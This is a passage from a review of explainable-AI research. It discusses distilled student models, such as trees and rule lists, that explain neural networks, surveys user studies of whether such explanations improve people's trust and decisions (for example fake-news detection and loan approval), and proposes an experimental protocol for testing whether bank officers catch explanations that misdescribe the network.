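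With 80 rules each, RuleExplorer's selection matched the ensemble at least as well as RuleMatrix's rule list in all 12 comparisons, and almost 11 percentage points better in one. RuleExplorer has an advantage because it can take rules directly from the ensemble. A deep network contains no such rules, so to use RuleExplorer on one, someone would first have to distil the network into a large set of rules and check that set against the network.

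The view should show the fidelity of the version of the student currently on screen. If a student tree agrees with the network on 95% of applicants but its collapsed version agrees on only 88%, the view should display 88% when the tree is collapsed. Di Castro and Bertini's tree updates its fidelity score each time a user collapses a branch. DeforestVis, which Li and colleagues mention, instead lets users add simplified trees step by step and watch how fidelity changes, so they can stop when another tree no longer adds enough to justify reading it.

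## Testing whether the views help people judge explanations

A loan officer may find a view clear and pleasant to use and still approve the wrong applications. Most of the tool evaluations described so far could not have revealed this, because they only tested whether people could read a display or asked what they thought of it. To find out whether a view improves people's judgement, researchers need a controlled experiment in which they randomly give people different versions of the view and compare what they do.

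### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

| Outcome | How to measure it | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ratings of clarity, usefulness, trust or felt understanding | The officer gives the tree 6 out of 7 for clarity |
| Predicting the model's output | People guess the output for new cases before they see it | The officer guesses the network's rating for 8 of 10 applicants |
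| Doing the task better | Compare people's final decisions with the true outcomes | The officer approves fewer loans that end in default |
| Relying on the model only when it is right | Measure how often people follow right predictions and, separately, how often they follow wrong ones | The officer follows 80% of right ratings and 20% of wrong ones |
| Noticing that an explanation is wrong | Show explanations already known to be right or wrong, and count how many of each people reject | The officer rejects a path through the tree that ends in a different rating from the network's |

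Ratings are the easiest to collect and the least informative. Even a bad explanation can get high ratings, as when law students trusted Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading student models.

Tests of prediction should have people predict the network's behavior. The 46 graduate students in the Bastani study answered questions about a tree or rule list, which shows that they could read it. Someone can read a tree correctly and still be wrong about the network where the two differ. In *LIMEtree* (2020), by contrast, researchers showed people a student tree and asked how the black box would behave. An easier test is to ask people which features matter. Sivaprasad and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, had people pick the features they thought influenced a prediction of heart disease, before and after they read the explanation.

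An agreement rate alone cannot show whether people rely on the network at the right times. Suppose the network is right about 75 of 100 applications, and each decision is a simple yes or no. One officer follows 60 of the 75 right predictions and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. Another follows 49 of the right predictions and 16 of the wrong ones. Both agree with the network 65% of the time, but the first makes 80 correct decisions and the second only 58.

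Noticing a wrong explanation is also different from noticing a wrong prediction. If the network's rating of an applicant is correct but the student model's explanation of it is false, the officer should accept the rating and reject the explanation. The officer should do the reverse when the student accurately shows why the network made a mistake.

### An experiment with a fake-news detector

The Texas A&M team behind XFake ran one of the few controlled experiments in which some of the explanations came from a distilled student model. For *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2021), Mohseni, Yang and colleagues recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analyzed data from 201, excluding 19 who spent less than ten minutes on the task or hardly interacted with the system.

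Participants went through a queue of news stories and had to share 12 that they believed were true. They could also report a story as fake or skip it. Each person used one of five versions of the system:

- **No assistant.** Participants saw only a headline and a list of related articles.
- **Prediction only.** They could also open the model's verdict and its confidence.
- **Word heat maps.** These highlighted the words in the headline and articles that the model had weighted most.
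- **Article and source scores.** Charts showed how much each article mattered, and how much weight went to the headline, the articles and their sources.
- **All explanations.** This version combined the heat maps and the scores.

The model averaged the outputs of four classifiers, including a student made of 60 boosted trees that the team had trained to imitate a deep network. The student's output counted towards the verdict in every version with an assistant. In the last two versions, it also supplied a chart comparing the headline, articles and sources. Users saw its importance scores but not its trees, and Mohseni and colleagues don't report how closely it matched the deep network.

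Half the stories in the queue were fake. The researchers arranged the queue so that one wrong prediction followed every three right ones, which fixed the model's accuracy at 75% for every participant. Participants never learned which predictions were wrong.

When people saw all the explanations, 75.05% of the stories they shared were true, compared with 68.4% when they had no assistant. This difference was borderline significant (p = 0.050). People who saw all the explanations did not do significantly better than people who saw only the prediction, so the prediction may account for the gain. Someone who shared every story that the model classified as true would also have reached about 75%.

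For the last four stories, participants guessed the model's verdict before seeing it. The table shows the results for the four versions with an assistant. The agreement rate is the share of shared or reported stories for which the participant opened the prediction and made the same judgement.

| Version | Guessed the model's verdict | Estimated the model's accuracy at | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
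| Prediction only | between the two figures below | 53.05% | about 0.70 |
| Word heat maps | 54.65% | 45.55% | 0.51 |
| Article and source scores | between 54.65% and 62.20% | 58.70% | about 0.70 |
| All explanations | 62.20% | 50.38% | about 0.70 |

People who saw all the explanations got about 2.5 of the four verdicts right, compared with 2 for random guessing. They did significantly better than people who saw only heat maps, but no kind of explanation gave a significant improvement over seeing only the prediction.

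### Did the heat maps prevent overtrust?

Mohseni and colleagues interpret the low agreement in the heat-map group as a success because, in their view, people saw that the system was judging news by keywords, recognised this as a poor method and sensibly trusted it less. Participants' comments give this some support. In the heat-map group, 63.5% mentioned the importance of keywords when describing how the system worked, compared with 17.9% of those who saw only predictions.

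But the model was right just as often for this group as for the others, so this group had no more reason to distrust it. Every group underestimated the model's accuracy, putting it well below 75%, and the heat-map group's estimate was the furthest off. Some of the distrust may also have come from a false belief that the model used only words, since the heat maps showed nothing else. The model also took account of the related articles as a whole and where they came from.

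The size of the drop also counts against this reading. If people had become better at rejecting wrong predictions, agreement should have fallen mainly for those predictions. Only about a quarter of the predictions were wrong, so for these alone to cause a fall of 0.19, the other groups must have accepted at least 76% of them and the heat-map group almost none. It is much more likely that the heat-map group also agreed less often with right predictions. Mohseni and colleagues don't report agreement separately for right and wrong predictions. They also left the heat-map group out of the comparison of shared news, so there is no evidence that its members made better decisions.

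A simpler explanation is that the heat maps discouraged people from using the assistant. A prediction that someone never opened could not count as agreement, and the heat-map group opened significantly fewer predictions than the group with all the explanations. The group with all the explanations opened 95% of predictions, so it agreed with about 74% of those it saw. If the heat-map group agreed at the same rate, its overall agreement of 0.51 would mean it opened only 69% of predictions. The paper doesn't report the share it actually opened.

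The results therefore support the claim that heat maps reduced reliance, but not that they prevented overtrust. The team had predicted the opposite effect, that explanations would make people trust and rely on the assistant, according to Mohseni's (2020) dissertation on the project, *A Multidisciplinary Design and Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Systems*. The team also wanted to know whether nonsensical explanations would keep people from trusting the assistant too much. According to the published paper's abstract, which is worded more carefully than the 2020 version, people adjusted their trust to their "perceptions of model limitations", which may differ from the actual limitations.

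### How much detail to show

In *How Level of Explanation Detail Affects Human Performance in Interpretable Intelligent Systems*, Linder, Mohseni and colleagues (2021) varied how much explanation people got from a system that checks news statements. More detail helped people understand the model but took more time and attention, much as in XFake's crowd test. An officer with three minutes per application may therefore do worse with the more detailed explanations.

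Better layout can save some of that time. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations for very small screens, people acted faster on structured explanations than on unstructured ones, with no significant difference in understanding. The evidence on interactive displays is mixed. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment with 199 people in which an interactive view of a university admissions model improved understanding more than a static one did. It also describes studies in which interaction did not help.

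The largest experiments on this question used a linear model that was not distilled from a deep network. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people over four experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the model's help. Some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but its predictions for the apartments were almost always the same, so only the presentation differed.

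People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, and people who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model were worst at guessing its predictions. But the two-feature group followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, even though following it more would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first experiment, the two-feature group said they were more confident in the model, but they still didn't follow it more closely.

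The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see that weight stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who could not, even though seeing it might have helped them spot the problem.

Later experiments suggest why. In the third, people estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note about the strange layout, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra information had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. A bank could therefore ask officers for their own judgement first and mark unusual applications.

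These participants saw the actual model, so the explanation was never wrong. An officer who sees a student model instead has to watch for both an unusual applicant and a mismatch between the student and the network, which is probably harder.

### Experts who trust the charts

Training in machine learning doesn't solve the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists explore a model of people's incomes. Some used the curves of an additive model, and others used SHAP, a program that explains a model with Shapley values. The researchers had built common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age.

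Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Four of the 11 questioned the spike, and only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three different names. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the names of the most and least important features swapped. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, no more likely to express suspicion, and no less willing to deploy the model. Two-thirds of all participants considered the model ready for use.

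People who saw the additive model's curves answered more questions correctly and reported less mental effort than people who saw SHAP explanations. They were also more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. This favours additive students, although the curves in this study described the model exactly.

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked people to guess someone's age from a photograph with the help of a model. Seeing the model's prediction made people more accurate. Adding a picture meant to show which regions had influenced the model did not significantly change their accuracy or trust, whether the picture came from a good model, came from a bad one or was random. By contrast, Papenmeier varied how truthful the explanations were in a student thesis and found that untruthful ones could lower trust, although the model's accuracy affected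 trust more.

Part of the reason may be that people often don't read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants failed an attention test hidden in the explanation. They spent much less time on the AI's suggestion and its explanation when the suggestion matched their own first choice. An officer who already plans to refuse an applicant may therefore miss an error in the explanation of the network's refusal.

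### Feeling that one understands

Explanations of single cases can leave people with a false sense that they understand the whole model. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* with a model that predicts loan defaults from seven features. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with red shading on the values that raised the predicted risk and blue on those that lowered it. They could load more requests or enter a made-up one to see its prediction.

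One group of 40 people did the study with a moderator, and another 107 did it alone online. The online group rated their understanding of the model on a scale from 1 to 7 at five points:

| When they rated it | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After describing the model in writing | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.63 |
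| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

In the test, participants predicted the model's output for six new requests and picked the riskiest or safest request from two sets of three. Guessing would give 1.86 right answers on average. The online group got 2.66 and the moderated group 2.85, so they had learned something from the explanations, but much less than they thought. Taking the test hardly affected the online group's confidence. It fell only when they saw their results, ending up lower than before they had seen any explanations.

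This is a reason to be careful with studies that measure only perceptions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured how 128 people's perceived understanding and trust changed when a language model explained charts about an AI system to them. In written comments, 62.5% reported better understanding, more trust or both. Chromik and colleagues would also have found an improvement in perceived understanding if they had stopped their study after the second rating.

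An inexpensive remedy for the bank is to add a short quiz to the training. Officers would predict the network's rating for a few applicants and then see how they did.

### Fact-checking studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent fact-checking experiments mostly confirm that people can like explanations without benefiting from them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review a language model's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. One group got the verdict and a certainty score with no explanation. The other groups also got a written explanation, either of the verdict or of why the model was more or less certain. Everyone could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on.

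| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Difference (points) | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 | 3.32 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 | 3.88 |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 | 3.80 |

People found the written explanations more helpful, but the explanations didn't make them better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. People also opened all the documents less often when they had an explanation, 55% to 57% of the time compared with 83% without one. Some participants said that a mismatch between the explanation and the documents had helped them spot a mistake. This suggests that people can catch a bad explanation when they have something independent to compare it with. For a student model, they could compare the explanation with the original network's output on the same case and on altered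 copies of it.

Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) also tested explanations for fact-checking. A summary by BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, reports that every type of explanation made the system seem more useful, and that free-text explanations made it easiest to understand. The explanations did not consistently improve accuracy, and sometimes made people overconfident. In a student thesis, Yao (2026) compared five versions of a tool for judging misinformation, including one that showed only the prediction. AI assistance did not improve accuracy overall, and people ended up agreeing with wrong advice about as often with highlighted words as without them.

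*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), another survey, lists several studies in which people made more accurate decisions with explanations, especially ones that highlighted the important parts of a text. It also describes a study in which explanations helped novices but made experts less accurate, so a bank can't assume that a result from online volunteers will hold for its loan officers.

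Professionals also may not want what these experiments tested. The fact-checkers Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed asked for explanations that trace the model's reasoning, cite specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and missing information. A fact-checker can trace a student's path from input to output, but the network may follow a different one.

### A test protocol

None of these experiments measured whether people notice when a student misdescribes its teacher. The bank could test this as follows:

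1. **Choose the cases.** Run the network and the student on past applications with known outcomes that neither model has learned from. Pick cases where the network is right and cases where it is wrong, and within each group include some where the student agrees and some where it doesn't. Compare the outputs on the application itself, since *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found that local students matched their target model markedly worse near the case being explained than across the whole neighbourhood.
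2. **Add explanations that are wrong in a subtler way.** Look for cases where both models give the same rating but for different reasons. For example, the student's rating may change when one missed payment is removed, while the network's does not.
3. **Form the groups.** Randomly assign officers to see no AI output, the network's prediction alone, the prediction with the student's explanation, or the prediction and explanation with fidelity marks and both models' outputs. Everyone reviews the same applications.
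4. **Record decisions twice.** Have officers decide on each application before they see any AI output and again afterwards. Log whether they open the explanation and how long they spend on it.
5. **Test prediction.** For some new applications, ask officers to guess the network's rating before they see it. Include cases where following the student would give the wrong answer.
6. **Test whether they catch bad explanations.** In the first half of the session, count how often officers question an explanation without being asked. In the second half, ask after each one whether it correctly describes the network's decision.
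7. **Collect ratings before and after officers see their scores,** and report them separately from everything else.

Without the group that sees only predictions, Mohseni and colleagues could have credited their explanations with a gain that may have come from the predictions alone. This group has no explanations to reject, so the sixth step compares only the two groups that see explanations.

The score for catching wrong explanations has to include false alarms, where an officer rejects a right explanation. An officer who rejects 8 of 12 wrong explanations and 2 of 12 right ones can tell them apart fairly well. An officer who rejects all 24 catches every wrong explanation but can't tell the wrong ones from the right ones.

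If the fidelity marks raised the share of officers who catch a particular bad explanation from 50% to 70%, a test with about 90 officers per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A bank with fewer officers could have each one judge more cases, though this helps less than adding officers.

The test will probably make officers look more careful than they are. A student with 95% fidelity disagrees with its network on about one application in 20, so a session of 24 would normally include only one disagreement. A useful test needs more than that, and officers who keep seeing bad explanations will start to look for them. Starting with a long run of ordinary applications reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

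Several studies include parts of this design. Mohseni and colleagues had a group that saw only predictions, but they did not select cases where the student and its teacher disagreed. Kaur and colleagues used explanations they knew to be wrong and counted expressions of suspicion, but had no group without explanations. Chu, Roy and Andreas used random explanations and measured accuracy and trust. *LIMEtree* asked people about the black box after showing them a student, but did not plant disagreements between the two. No published study appears to have combined planted disagreements, a group that sees only the prediction, and a measure of whether people catch the disagreements, although one may have gone unnoticed.
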